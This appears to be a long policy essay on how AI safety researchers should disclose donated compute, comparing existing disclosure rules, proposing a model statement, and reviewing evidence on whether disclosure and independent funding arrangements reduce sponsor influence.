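NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* comes closest to what safety research needs, because it mentions compute by name. Authors whose papers are accepted must list any outside support for the work in the 36 months before submission, such as computing hardware, cloud services or programming support. They must separately declare financial relationships of any amount that people might think influenced the paper, including donated hardware or cloud time that they used for something else.

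Authors don't have to report how much compute they received, who picked the project or whether the donor read the paper first. The statement also comes too late for reviewers, who judge a paper without knowing who supplied the chips. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors in its handbook to leave acknowledgements out of the submitted version, because reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote it. Authors may also post the paper as a preprint, where people can read it for months before any statement is due.

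The 36-month period also ends at submission, so the literal wording would not cover extra credits that a cloud company gives authors for experiments they report in their replies to reviewers. The rule does not assign anyone to check the statements. NeurIPS is stricter about authors' affiliations, which it uses to avoid assigning reviewers their colleagues' papers. It may reject a paper without review if an author's profile is out of date.

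Journals differ in how far back authors' disclosures must go. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* gives the limits as five years for *Science*, four for *PNAS* and three for *Nature*. An author whose credits from Microsoft ran out four and a half years ago would therefore have to declare them to *Science* but not to the other two. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also report that journals have few formal ways to ensure that declarations are accurate or to check them afterwards.

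Many medical journals use a disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Authors list all support for the work itself, however old, and other relevant ties from the past 36 months. The form has no field for the amount and does not mention compute, although donated chips might count as "provision of study materials", one of its examples of support. EASE's *Declaration of competing interests*, written for science editors, repeats that example. The ICMJE form defines relevance broadly. A researcher writing about high blood pressure should declare ties to every company that makes drugs for it, even if the paper mentions none of those drugs. By the same reasoning, someone who writes about caps on training should declare ties to every company that sells chips.

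ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* also requires authors to describe the sponsor's role in designing the study, interpreting the data and writing the report, along with any restrictions on publication. If the sponsor had no such role, authors must say so. Journals may ask to see the agreement in confidence, and deliberate omission counts as misconduct.

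Of these rules, only the US federal one clearly requires researchers to state a contribution's value. The National Science Foundation's *Common Form for Current and Pending (Other) Support* (2023) requires senior researchers to list in-kind contributions worth $5,000 or more, with the source, an estimated dollar value and the time they will spend on the associated work. They must certify their answers and can be prosecuted for false ones. The National Institutes of Health adopted the common forms for deadlines from 25 January 2026, according to UMBC's *NIH's Implementation of Common Forms for Biographical Sketch*.

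However, the form's main purpose is to show whether applicants are overcommitted or already have money for the same work. Applicants can leave out a contribution that takes none of their time. Stanford's *NSF Current and Pending Support Resources* explains that in-kind support for the proposed project goes in the part of the application that describes facilities and equipment. The section with the dollar value covers support for the researcher's other work. A cloud company's credits could therefore be central to a project without appearing in the field for their dollar value.

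| | NeurIPS | ICMJE | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is compute named? | Yes, as hardware and cloud services | No, but "study materials" might cover it | No, but "equipment" and "services" might cover it |
| Must authors give a value? | No | No | Yes, for some support worth $5,000 or more |
| What period counts? | 36 months before submission | No limit for the work itself, 36 months for other ties | Current and pending support |
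| Who sees the answer? | Readers of accepted papers | Editors, then readers | The funding agency and its reviewers |
| Who can check it? | Nobody named | Editors, who can ask for the agreement | The agency, which can ask for supporting documents |

Weak enforcement is common in other fields too. *Conflicts of Interest in Research Across Scholarly Disciplines* (Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues) examined 159 policies for researchers in economics, engineering, environmental toxicology and chemistry, law, and medicine. Only 16 (10%) covered how to enforce both the duty to disclose and the handling of what people disclosed.

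### What slips through

Donated compute credits can reach a laboratory without the donor's name attached. Suppose Microsoft gives a university $1 million in credits, and the university's computing office divides them among the staff. Rutgers' *Pre-award and Post-award Disclosure Resource Guide* (2026) lists broadly available core facilities and shared equipment among the items researchers need not disclose to the NSF. That exemption makes sense for a university's own microscope, but it also means a researcher can honestly thank the computing office and never mention Microsoft. The NeurIPS rule on outside support might cover the gift if the researcher knows where the credits came from.

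Discounts and early access to new chips can go undisclosed because the NSF does not require researchers to report gifts. Its definition of a gift, which Utah Valley University (2020) reproduces, includes discounts, special access, equipment time and free services, so free help from an engineer may also count. Early access can be worth more than a discount because whoever gets a new chip first can publish first.

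At Stanford, support doesn't count as a gift if the donor expects a benefit in return, such as access to students or results, and the researcher must report it once it is worth $5,000. Compute from a supplier that hopes only for goodwill would probably count as a gift. It might not if the supplier's engineer learns how the experiments work, though the researcher is the first to judge whether it does.

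Foundations and pooled funds also hide suppliers. When several donors have paid into a gift fund, Stanford lets researchers give the source as "multiple donors". An older model policy for science journals, described in Research Information's *New common policy for science journals*, would have required authors to disclose ties to any nonprofit that got at least half of its funding from companies. That rule would not cover a fund that got 40% of its money from Nvidia. It might not cover the Huang foundation either, although the foundation's wealth is in Nvidia shares, because a gift from a company's founder is not a gift from the company.

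ICMJE explicitly lists shares and share options as financial relationships. The NeurIPS rule requires authors to list "all sources of revenue paid or promised to be paid", and its examples are jobs, fees, travel and donations. An author who owns Nvidia shares and has no plans to sell them might reasonably conclude that the NeurIPS rule doesn't cover them.

Support can also drop out of disclosures as researchers use it up. Stanford tells staff not to report support that has ended, and to value a gift fund by its current balance. If a laboratory had spent $96,000 of a $100,000 gift, the remaining $4,000 would fall below the $5,000 threshold, even though the gift might have paid for most of the laboratory's recent work.

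### Failures of disclosure in AI

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 17 authors argued that far-reaching AI policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that five of them had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. Others had co-founded companies, including Together AI, which rents out GPUs. A note added to the article in October 2024 stated that "Several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation", but did not name the authors or the companies.

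Casper and colleagues disagree with the article's approach to policy, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses. But the ties were real and easy to verify, and one was to a company that sells compute. The later note also shows why a rule must require names, because readers learned that they should be cautious but not what they should be cautious about.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI released in November 2024. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's funding only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's record score on the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch later explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this until around then. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying.

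OpenAI was acting as an AI developer with a model to test, but a cloud company could put the same kind of clause in an agreement for compute credits. Researchers who accepted it would have to break either their contract or the disclosure rule. A conference can prevent this by announcing that it won't publish work whose authors have agreed to hide a sponsor. Researchers then have a reason to refuse the clause before they sign.

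Sometimes disclosure fails because of the rules more than the authors' conduct. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 language-processing papers from Association for Computational Linguistics venues. About 28% had at least one author with a company affiliation, and in 2024 more than a third did. As of February 2025, the association's code of ethics did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, though academic journals required the same people to do so.

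Bosten and Kleinberg count any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, without implying that the author acted on it. The affiliations were printed on the papers, so their figure measures how common such ties are, not how many authors hid them. It also misses most compute sponsorship, since a university team's paper would count as free of conflict even if every experiment ran on donated AWS credits. Bosten and Kleinberg propose a simple statement or checkbox at submission. Readers would learn little about a gift of compute from a checkbox alone, because a student with $50 of credits and a laboratory with $5 million would tick the same box.

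Researchers may also disclose funding without seeing it as a competing interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several articles whose authors named a company as a funder and then declared no competing interests. They also found that Meta's research blog listed more than a thousand recipients of its grants or fellowships, while an index of scholarly work contained only 472 papers in which independent academics acknowledged Meta's funding. Comparing people with papers doesn't measure nondisclosure exactly, because some recipients may have published nothing relevant and others several papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues attribute the problem to lax norms and a lack of awareness rather than deliberate concealment, which suggests that asking researchers specific questions would help.

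### A model rule and a completed example

The table sets out a rule that would close most of these gaps. The right-hand column applies it to a fictional project and company. A university team tested whether one AI model could catch AI agents hiding their mistakes. Harrow Cloud gave the university computing credits, and the university's computing office passed some of them on to the team. Today, the team might have written only, "We thank the university's research computing office for access to GPUs."

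| Field | What authors must give | Entry for the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Who paid, who runs the machines, and anyone in between | Harrow Cloud gave the credits and runs the machines. The university's computing office passed them on. |
| Kind of support | Credits, hardware, discount, early access, engineers' time or cash | Cloud credits and 40 hours of a Harrow engineer's time |
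| Amount | Type of chip, hours used, and list price | 30,000 H100-hours at $3 an hour, or $90,000 |
| Share of the project's compute | Supported hours divided by all hours, including failed runs | 75% (30,000 of 40,000 hours). The rest came from the university's own cluster. Without the credits, the team would have tested one model and not three. |
| Who selected the project | The people who chose it, and whoever set the topic | Five professors chose it. Harrow set the theme, "safe deployment of AI agents". |
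| Conditions | Expiry, limits on use, publicity and renewal | The credits lasted 12 months and worked only at Harrow. The team has applied for more. |
| Right to review | Who could read, change or delay the paper, and whether they did | Harrow had 30 days to request the removal of confidential information. It asked for one deletion, about its network, and the team agreed. |
| Other ties | Jobs, fees and shares in any compute supplier | One author owns $20,000 of Nvidia shares. |

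The thank-you sentence is true, but a reader could not learn from it that Harrow was involved. The full entry shows that Harrow chose the theme but not the project. A proposal to study whether companies should deploy such agents at all might not have qualified. The entry also shows that the team hopes for more credits and so has a reason to stay on good terms with Harrow.

Authors should give the amount in both chip-hours and money because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Chip-hours show how large the experiments were, but some chips are faster than others. List price exaggerates the value of most gifts, but anyone can check it. Since the team gives the hourly price, a reader who thinks $2 is more realistic can work out that the credits were worth $60,000. Credits for using a company's models often have no known number of chip-hours, so authors would give only the money for those.

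The supplier's share of the project's compute shows how far the team depended on the supplier. Authors need records of every run to calculate it, including runs they left out of the paper, because a total reconstructed from memory will probably be wrong. If they don't know the total, they should write "unknown" and explain why. An engineer's help isn't compute, so they would report it in hours.

The rule needs to limit how far a pooled fund's money is traced, because tracing every grant from a large charity in full would take too much work. A workable limit would be to name any compute supplier that provided at least 10% of the fund's money, and any foundation whose wealth is mainly in one supplier's shares. Researchers can't be expected to find this out themselves, so the fund would have to list the names in its grant letter, and a disclosure could no longer just say "multiple donors."

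Authors would have to write "none" in the review field if the supplier had no rights, because a blank could mean that they forgot to answer. ICMJE already requires an equivalent statement. The rule should also require authors to say whether the supplier used any right it had, since a company that could delay a security paper for 90 days but did not is in a different position from one that delayed it for the full 90.

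Company researchers need a slightly different version of the rule. NeurIPS lets authors leave their primary affiliation out of the declaration of competing interests, since it already appears on the paper. A Google DeepMind team could therefore use $9 million worth of Google's chips and report nothing about them, while a university team with $90,000 in credits would have to fill in eight fields. Company staff should at least report how much compute they used and whether their employer had to approve the paper, because internal approval gives a company more control over publication than most gifts of credits do.

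### When and where the statement appears

Authors could file the whole statement when they submit the paper, and only the conference's organisers would see it until the decision. This would keep reviewing anonymous and have authors record the details while they remember them better. Reviewers could see a version without names, such as "a cloud company supplied 75% of the compute and could read the paper first". Anyone who posted a preprint would have to attach the full statement, so readers would have it for much of the time when safety papers get the most attention. Authors would update the statement if they received more support before publication.

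PubMed, a free database of medical research, shows why the statement should have its own required field. In 2017, at the request of health campaigners, scientists and five US senators, PubMed added a place for conflict-of-interest statements below the abstract, but journals do not have to fill it in. Rogus, Ross and Lurie (2024), in *Adoption of the voluntary conflict of interest statement on PubMed*, checked 3,888 articles from 40 leading journals. Of the 1,174 whose authors disclosed a financial tie somewhere in the article, only 63% had a statement on PubMed.

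None of the ties that authors disclosed in the acknowledgements or funding section reached PubMed. Journals also varied widely. All 33 *Cell* articles with a disclosed tie had a statement on PubMed, but only one of 37 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* did. Authors usually thank companies for compute credits in the acknowledgements, so these disclosures would be especially easy to lose.

*The Search for Conflicts of Interest* (Gaur, Balalau et al.) proposes using a language model to extract financial ties from the text of papers. That could help with papers already published. For new ones, collecting the eight answers separately from the start would be simpler and more reliable.

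### Thresholds and the burden on small teams

The federal threshold of $5,000 is too high to be the only test. At $3 an hour, it equals nearly 1,700 chip-hours, while the *Margin Dynamics* experiments used only 153. A supplier could provide all the compute for a respectable safety paper and stay far below the limit. But with no threshold, even a student who used ten free hours on a public service would have to fill in eight fields.

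A better rule would require the full statement in either of two cases:

- the support from one supplier was worth at least $5,000
- it was worth at least $1,000 and provided more than half of the project's compute.

Below that amount, one line naming the supplier and the kind of support would be enough. *Margin Dynamics* would have needed only that line if a donor had provided its compute. Authors should add up everything they received from a supplier for the project, so that five gifts of $4,000 count as $20,000.

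The full statement should apply at any value if the supplier had a right to review the paper, or if the paper evaluates the supplier's products or discusses rules that would affect its sales. A policy paper may use no compute, so a threshold based on chip-hours would exempt the research where a supplier has most at stake. Authors could declare direct shareholdings above $5,000 and leave out broad investment funds, since almost anyone with a pension owns a little of Nvidia and a declaration that everybody makes doesn't help readers.

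The NSF estimates that its own form takes two hours on average. A three-person nonprofit that published six papers a year would spend 12 hours a year on forms of similar length, without a university office to help. But most of the answers would be the same for every paper that used the same gift, so the team could fill those in once, give the record a number, and add only the hours and share of compute for each paper.

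Suppliers could do much of the remaining work. A cloud company has to count hours to know when credits run out, so it could send each recipient a record of the amount, dates and conditions. Some programmes already routinely use cost estimates. For example, researchers who request cloud computing through the NSF must give the expected annual and total cost at current prices. For a small team, the hardest field to fill in may be the right to review, because the team has to understand a contract written by the supplier's lawyers. If the supplier published a standard agreement, the team could cite it instead of interpreting the terms itself.

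Some suppliers will object that disclosure would reveal confidential discounts. The rule avoids most of this problem by using list prices, and authors who received a discount could report its size as a broad range, such as 25% to 50%. A harder objection is that disclosure falls mainly on people who can't afford their own machines. A rich laboratory that buys its chips has little to report, so it may look less biased than a poor one whose work is just as independent. The form should therefore state that accepting compute is normal and that reporting it is not an admission of fault.

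### What funders should publish

Nobody can check a disclosure statement against private records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could compare Meta's grants with acknowledgements only because Meta had named recipients on its blog, and even that list left out informal grants. A compute supplier could publish a yearly table showing each project's title and recipient, the compute hours granted and used, the dates, and who selected the project. The table should also list discounts, early access and loans of engineers, which are the hardest for outsiders to find.

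Pooled funds would need to show how much each donor gave and whether it came as cash or credits. For the Alignment Project, AISI would add Microsoft's contribution and each project's AWS credits to the list of grants it already publishes. Universities that pass on donated credits could publish who donated them and which groups used them. Donor-advised funds are the hardest case, because American law lets the charity keep the donor's name private. A laboratory could refuse the money unless the charity names the donor, or accept it and report that the charity would not name them.

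Suppliers and funds should also publish their calls for proposals and the number of applications and awards on each topic. Readers could then see, for example, that a programme received 12 proposals on limits to training and funded none, which disclosures by successful applicants could not show. Counts by topic would usually protect rejected applicants' privacy, although people might guess who wrote the proposals if a topic had only one or two.

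Conferences could then check a sample of statements. If organisers picked 100 papers at random, asked the authors for their credit agreements and usage records, and found errors in 20, the true error rate would probably be between 12% and 28%. That is precise enough to show whether the rule is working, and most authors would have no extra work. The sample should include papers that declare no support, because their authors may have left out a gift.

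Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals could retract papers whose authors fail to disclose conflicts of interest. This seems too harsh for a first mistake about compute. A student may not know that the university's credits came from Microsoft, and retraction would remove a sound result from the record along with the faulty disclosure. A public correction would be enough in most cases. NeurIPS already has a suitable penalty for deliberate concealment, since its handbook allows it to revoke a paper's publication status for breaches of its ethics code. NeurIPS would need to state clearly that a false funding statement is such a breach.

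## What disclosure achieves and what can be added to it

A disclosure statement is useful only if readers can respond to it sensibly. In experiments, people who learned of a conflict of interest have sometimes trusted the work less, often kept the same opinion, and occasionally made worse decisions than people who weren't told about it. Disclosure statements also can't show which topics a sponsor chose not to fund, so anyone worried about bias in which topics get studied has to look at how funders choose and pay for projects.

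### How readers respond to a declared interest

In 2012 Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each doctor read three summaries, which varied in the trial's rigour and funder (a large drug company, the National Institutes of Health, or none named). The doctors could tell the rigorous trials from the weak ones. But when trials were equally rigorous, they found the company-funded ones less credible and were less inclined to act on them.

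Some extra distrust of a company-funded trial is reasonable, because a reader can't tell from a summary whether the company withheld data or left other trials unpublished. But nobody knows how much distrust is right, and a doctor who discounts a rigorous trial may be ignoring good evidence. Readers could easily make the same mistake with safety papers that used donated compute, since most of these papers don't test anything the supplier sells.

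*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012) notes that the doctors also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about disclosing funders. Some may therefore have given the answer that seemed responsible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with French general practitioners, found no evidence that these disclosures had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (Graham and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap between opinion and behaviour among American obstetricians and gynaecologists. They said in a survey that clinicians should discount claims about a treatment when the researchers had financial ties, but they didn't do so in a randomised simulation.

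The most realistic test took place at a working journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) covers 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts over almost four years. Some reviewers of each manuscript received the authors' declarations of interest and others did not. On a scale of 1 to 5, reviewers who saw the declarations gave an average score of 2.74, compared with 2.70 from those who didn't. For manuscripts whose authors had declared an interest, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. Neither difference was statistically significant. The journal's editors had said that a gap of about 0.4 would change their decision on a paper, and the study was easily large enough to detect a gap that size.

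In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the declarations remembered seeing them. Reviewers generally believed that they could correct for a bias once they knew about it, yet 81% of those asked said that the declaration had not affected their written comments at all.

This is weaker evidence about company money than it first appears, because only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with a declared interest named a company, while 140 named a government. Among the 115, the scores differed by 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.30), so disclosure might have lowered them slightly.

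John and colleagues note that nobody tells reviewers how to respond to a conflict of interest. A reviewer could recommend rejection, check the methods more closely or consult another expert, and there is no agreement on which is right. If an AI conference gave its reviewers an anonymous account of a paper's donated compute, most scores would probably stay the same. The organisers would do better to include an instruction with it, such as requiring a methods specialist to examine any paper that evaluates its sponsor's product.

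### When disclosure makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can increase the bias in advice. Cain's doctoral dissertation describes a version of the experiment in which 147 students played a game with jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to a guesser, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. The researchers paid guessers for accuracy. They paid some advisers when the guess was accurate and others when it was too high. Some of the guessers whose advisers gained from high guesses saw that incentive disclosed in large type just below the advice.

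| Average over six jars (true value $18.16) | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4. Guessers allowed for some of this, but their errors still grew, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know about the conflict. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because guesses that were much too high offset others that were much too low. People generally undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth by accident.

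A second experiment avoided that problem by using houses near the university, which the guessers had good information about. Each guesser also kept the same adviser for four rounds. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that the guessers now discounted the conflicted advice substantially, but again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

Advisers probably exaggerate after disclosing because they expect listeners to discount their advice and want to compensate, or because they feel that misleading a listener who has been warned is acceptable. In a further study, participants judged misleading advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came before it. A smaller group of advisers became more careful after disclosing because they expected exaggeration to look suspicious.

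Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a game in which some advisers gained if a player chose the worse of two prize draws. When these advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of players followed the advice if the adviser's interest was hidden, compared with 81% if the adviser had to disclose it. After disclosure, players trusted the advice less but felt awkward rejecting it, since that would imply the adviser was corrupt. They were far less likely to give in if they learned of the conflict privately from someone else.

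The coin-jar experiments are less relevant to safety papers, because authors have to show their methods and a reader alone with a paper has nobody to offend. They are more relevant when an expert with ties to a supplier tells a minister in person what a cap on training would cost. The minister can't check the figure and may be reluctant to offend the expert by doubting it. It would help if the minister's staff had already found the tie in a funder's published records and asked an expert without such ties for a second estimate.

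Even second opinions have worked only under favourable conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they received both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the advice was biased. The last condition may be rare. Cain and Banker argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that experiments in which disclosure helps often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying.

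### What statements leave out

Researchers know much more about whether people disclose than about whether disclosure helps. Graham and colleagues reviewed 116 analyses from 81 papers on policies for company ties in medical research. In 91 of these analyses, researchers checked whether an organisation had a policy, whether authors had made a statement, or whether the statement matched other records. Graham and colleagues conclude that disclosure is not particularly effective at reducing the risk of bias, and they call for research on other remedies. They searched for papers that mentioned conflicts of interest or similar terms, so they could have missed work on remedies that go by other names, such as trial registration.

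Across studies, the share of disclosure statements that fully matched other records ranged from 1% to 94%. The high figures came partly from samples in which most authors had no ties to declare. In one study of doctors who had each received at least $1 million from a single maker of orthopaedic devices, only 15% consistently named the company in later papers.

Graham and colleagues also found too little research to say which kinds or amounts of support are riskiest. A threshold such as $5,000 for compute gifts is therefore a compromise between detail and paperwork, and nobody has shown that bias begins at that amount.

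Even perfect disclosure would not reveal topic skew. If a supplier turns down a team that wants to study limits on training, and the team gives up, no paper gets written, so there is no disclosure statement.

Someone who pooled the disclosure statements from many papers could learn more. The fairest comparison would be between papers from programmes where the supplier picked the projects and those where an independent panel or a ballot did, since all of these teams wanted compute. If 6 of 300 papers from the supplier's programmes dealt with limits on training, and 18 of 300 from the others did, the gap would be too large to put down to chance. It might still reflect differences in the calls for proposals, which a critic could check by reading them.

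Pooled statements could also show how many research groups get most of their compute from one company, and whether suppliers delay papers on some subjects more than others. John and colleagues point out that watchdog groups could use the statements even if peer reviewers did not. But somebody has to check the statements against the suppliers' records. In medicine, researchers can often do this because US law requires drug and device companies to report payments to doctors in a public database, but no similar database covers gifts of compute.

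### A precedent from the car industry

The American government and carmakers have jointly funded research on vehicle pollution through the Health Effects Institute since 1980, without either choosing the studies. In 1977 the Clean Air Act had required carmakers to test how emissions affect health. The companies got on badly with their regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and research had become another way for each side to defend its position. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, describes how the two sides founded the institute to produce results that both could trust. He was its president when he wrote the paper.

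The EPA's administrator and the main company sponsors agree on the institute's board. The board then appoints two committees without asking the sponsors' approval. One selects research by open competition, and the other reviews the results. Scientists can publish freely in journals, but they must also give the institute a full report of every analysis they performed. The institute publishes all results with the review committee's commentary. Sponsors can comment on the research priorities in the institute's five-year plans, but they have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies.

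The arrangement has lasted, and its researchers have reached conclusions that its sponsors might not have wanted. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study which found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced adverse birth outcomes. Scientists in the institute's energy programme, which ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips help to fund, found that oil and gas operations were the main source of air pollution around their study sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado.

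These examples come from the institute itself, and apparently nobody has compared its choice of topics with that of similar research elsewhere. Sponsors could also skew the topics through their comments on the five-year plan. A carmaker that can't block a study of diesel fumes might still argue that the next plan should concentrate on something else. The EPA's money makes this harder, since a regulator has its own reasons for wanting to know about harm. The EPA reports contributing $25 million for 2015 to 2020 (*Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*, 2019). On another page, it says that it provides half of the institute's core funds and that 28 companies provide the rest.

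If the companies matched the EPA's $25 million, the core budget was about $10 million a year. That is a fifth of the annual value Nvidia puts on its British compute pledge, so suppliers could afford an AI safety institute of this size. A committee could choose the projects, and a government could pay half in cash.

The balance between the sponsors would be harder to copy. Carmakers had a legal duty to test emissions, and paying a trusted institute was an attractive way to deal with it. No comparable law requires chip makers to study the effects of ever larger training runs. A government trying to attract data centres may, like the suppliers, want AI's use of compute to grow, and then its half of the money would not offset theirs.

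The institute takes no position on policy, because its board worries that people would read its later results as support for a stance it had already taken. An AI institute could follow the same rule. For example, it could measure how accurately governments can locate chips and leave others to argue about whether they should do so. That might make it easier for a chip maker to remain a sponsor.

Such care takes time. The institute had finished four of the 49 projects it had begun when US government auditors examined it in its early years, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*. An AI model can be obsolete before a review that slow is complete, so an AI institute would need to release results quickly and add the reviewers' commentary afterwards.

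### Arrangements that act on the choice of research

The table compares seven arrangements that suppliers, funders and universities could use separately or together. None has direct evidence from compute gifts.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, or credits that any supplier accepts | Dependence on one company | Smaller gifts, because idle chips are cheaper to give than cash | Indirect: scientists' choice of AI models varies with the type of gift |
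| Selection without the supplier | Industrial selection by the supplier | Panel members' time | Simulations, and the Health Effects Institute |
| A reserved share for work that needs no compute | Neglect of theory, law and interviews | Less money for experiments | None directly |
| Public computing | Suppliers deciding who gets chips | Large sums of public money | It reaches researchers, but its effect on topics is unknown |
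| Advance registration of evaluations | Selective reporting | Paperwork and some lost flexibility | Drug trials |
| A guaranteed right to publish | Suppliers blocking or changing results | Legal negotiation | The Health Effects Institute's practice |
| Funders who discount sponsored output | Public grants reinforcing a supplier's choices | Unfairness to some productive teams | A simulation |

Cash is the only one of these gifts that a theorist, a lawyer and an engineer can all use equally well. But it costs the supplier more to provide the same amount of compute this way. Suppose a cloud company has idle chips that cost 30 cents an hour to run, so that donating 100,000 hours costs it $30,000. If it gave the $30,000 in cash and the recipient rented chips elsewhere at $2 an hour, the money would buy only 15,000 hours. A team that needs one very large training run would be much worse off with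 the cash.

Credits that several suppliers accept would make researchers less dependent on any one company, though they would still favour compute-intensive research. A gift of both compute and cash may be the best compromise. If a supplier added $10,000 to a gift of 100,000 idle compute hours, a team could pay interview participants or part of a student's salary and still run its experiments.

Industrial selection requires the supplier to pick recipients, so giving that choice to an independent panel removes the supplier's most direct means of influence. The panel must also control the scope of the programme, because reviewers can't judge projects that never reach them or choose proposals that the call for applications has ruled out. The tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research had peer review, but it also funded work on secondhand smoke outside that process.

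Panel members also have preferences, and experts who run large experiments may find a proposal for a large experiment more exciting than a legal study, even without prompting from a supplier. A funder can reduce this problem by including theorists and social scientists. Suppliers know things that a panel may not, such as whether an experiment will run on a particular chip, and their engineers can answer such questions after the panel has chosen. The Alignment Project already keeps the staff who advise applicants off its final panel.

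A programme with $10 million of compute credits could set aside another $2 million in cash for projects that need no compute. At $100,000 each, that would fund 20 researchers for a year. Myers's study of biomedical scientists suggests that most applicants would be people who already do similar work. That would be fine, because the purpose is to keep them in the field.

The funder has to define the reserved share carefully. Some mathematical work on alignment needs no chips, but its success would let AI's use of compute grow. If such work won all the money, the programme would look balanced in its use of compute but still contain nothing on limiting compute. A funder concerned about that gap should name limits on compute as an eligible subject in the call. Reserving money for a topic also risks funding weak proposals, so unspent money should roll over to the next year.

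A public facility such as the one planned under NAIRR can give researchers chips without letting a supplier choose who gets them, but it is expensive. Khandelwal and colleagues found a price of just under $200,000 for an eight-chip machine, so 100 machines would cost almost $20 million before electricity, buildings and staff. The facility would also buy its chips from the same companies, and free public chips favour compute-intensive research just as free private ones do.

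**Advance registration.** Before testing a model for dangerous abilities, a team would record its version, the tasks, the number of attempts at each and the score that would count as dangerous. Readers could then see whether the team had changed the threshold after seeing the results or dropped a test that embarrassed the sponsor. In drug research, the advantage of sponsored drugs shrank after registration became compulsory, though other reforms came at about the same time.

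Publishing the tasks in advance would let developers train their models to pass. Teams could instead leave a sealed copy of the plan with a university or a journal, which would open it when the results appeared. A supplier could require teams to register before it releases credits, without seeing the plan. Much safety research is exploratory, and researchers should still report surprises, as long as they label them as unplanned. Registration would have almost no effect on which topics get studied, because teams register after choosing their subject.

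The agreement should let researchers publish any result, whatever it implies for the supplier. The supplier could ask them to remove its confidential information and to wait a fixed period, such as 90 days, before publishing a security flaw. It should have no power to edit the conclusions, and an honest supplier gives up very little by agreeing to these terms.

The clause doesn't stop researchers from softening their findings in the hope of more credits. A supplier could reduce that incentive by committing the whole gift at the start or letting an independent panel decide on renewals. The Health Effects Institute goes further and publishes everything itself, so a researcher can't quietly drop an unwelcome result.

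**Discounting sponsored output.** In Holman and Bruner's simulations, a public funder did much better when it ignored the extra output that company money had paid for. The doctors in Kesselheim's study instead trusted company-funded results less. A funder can discount the extra output even if it accepts that every sponsored paper is correct, because a team with free chips will probably publish more than an equally able team without them.

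A funder that ignored every paper produced with donated compute when comparing applicants would be unfair. If one laboratory published ten papers, five of them with donated compute, and another published five without any, the funder would treat the two as equal despite the first laboratory's additional work. It could instead ask each applicant for their best three papers and judge those on quality. It could also consider how much compute each team had, which disclosure statements would help it determine. Unlike the reviewers in the experiment by John and colleagues, the funder's staff would have a rule for using this information.

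### Would strict terms reduce the gifts?

A supplier that can't choose recipients, review papers or tie credits to its own machines has fewer reasons to give. If it gives less, some useful safety research won't happen, and the teams with the least money will suffer most. This is a serious objection to such limits, particularly to demanding cash instead of idle chips.

Some companies pay for research they don't control. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists more than 20 makers of vehicles and engines, including Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen. Their duty to test emissions may explain why the first carmakers joined, but it can't explain why oil companies pay for HEI's energy programme. According to HEI Energy's *Sponsors*, the programme selects, oversees and reviews all its research independently of its sponsors. They presumably value results that regulators and courts will believe,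 and a compute supplier that wants the public to trust AI has a similar reason to pay for research it can't influence. Still, the list includes only companies that accepted the terms, and others may have stayed away because of them.

A smaller gift can also do more good than a larger one. Suppose a gift on loose terms supports 20 compute-intensive projects, but 10 of the teams abandon other safety research for them, so the field gains 10 projects. If strict terms cut the gift to 14 projects and only two teams abandon other work, the field gains 12. The result depends on how many teams switch, which nobody has measured. If none switched, the strict terms would leave the field with six fewer projects.

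Recipients could start by asking for the right to publish and selection by an independent panel, which are the terms easiest for an honest supplier to accept. If a supplier rejects even these, the refusal is some evidence about why it is giving. Universities would be in a stronger position if they agreed on a standard contract, because a supplier that dislikes one university's conditions can easily take its chips to another. Small nonprofits could use the same contract without negotiating with the supplier's lawyers.
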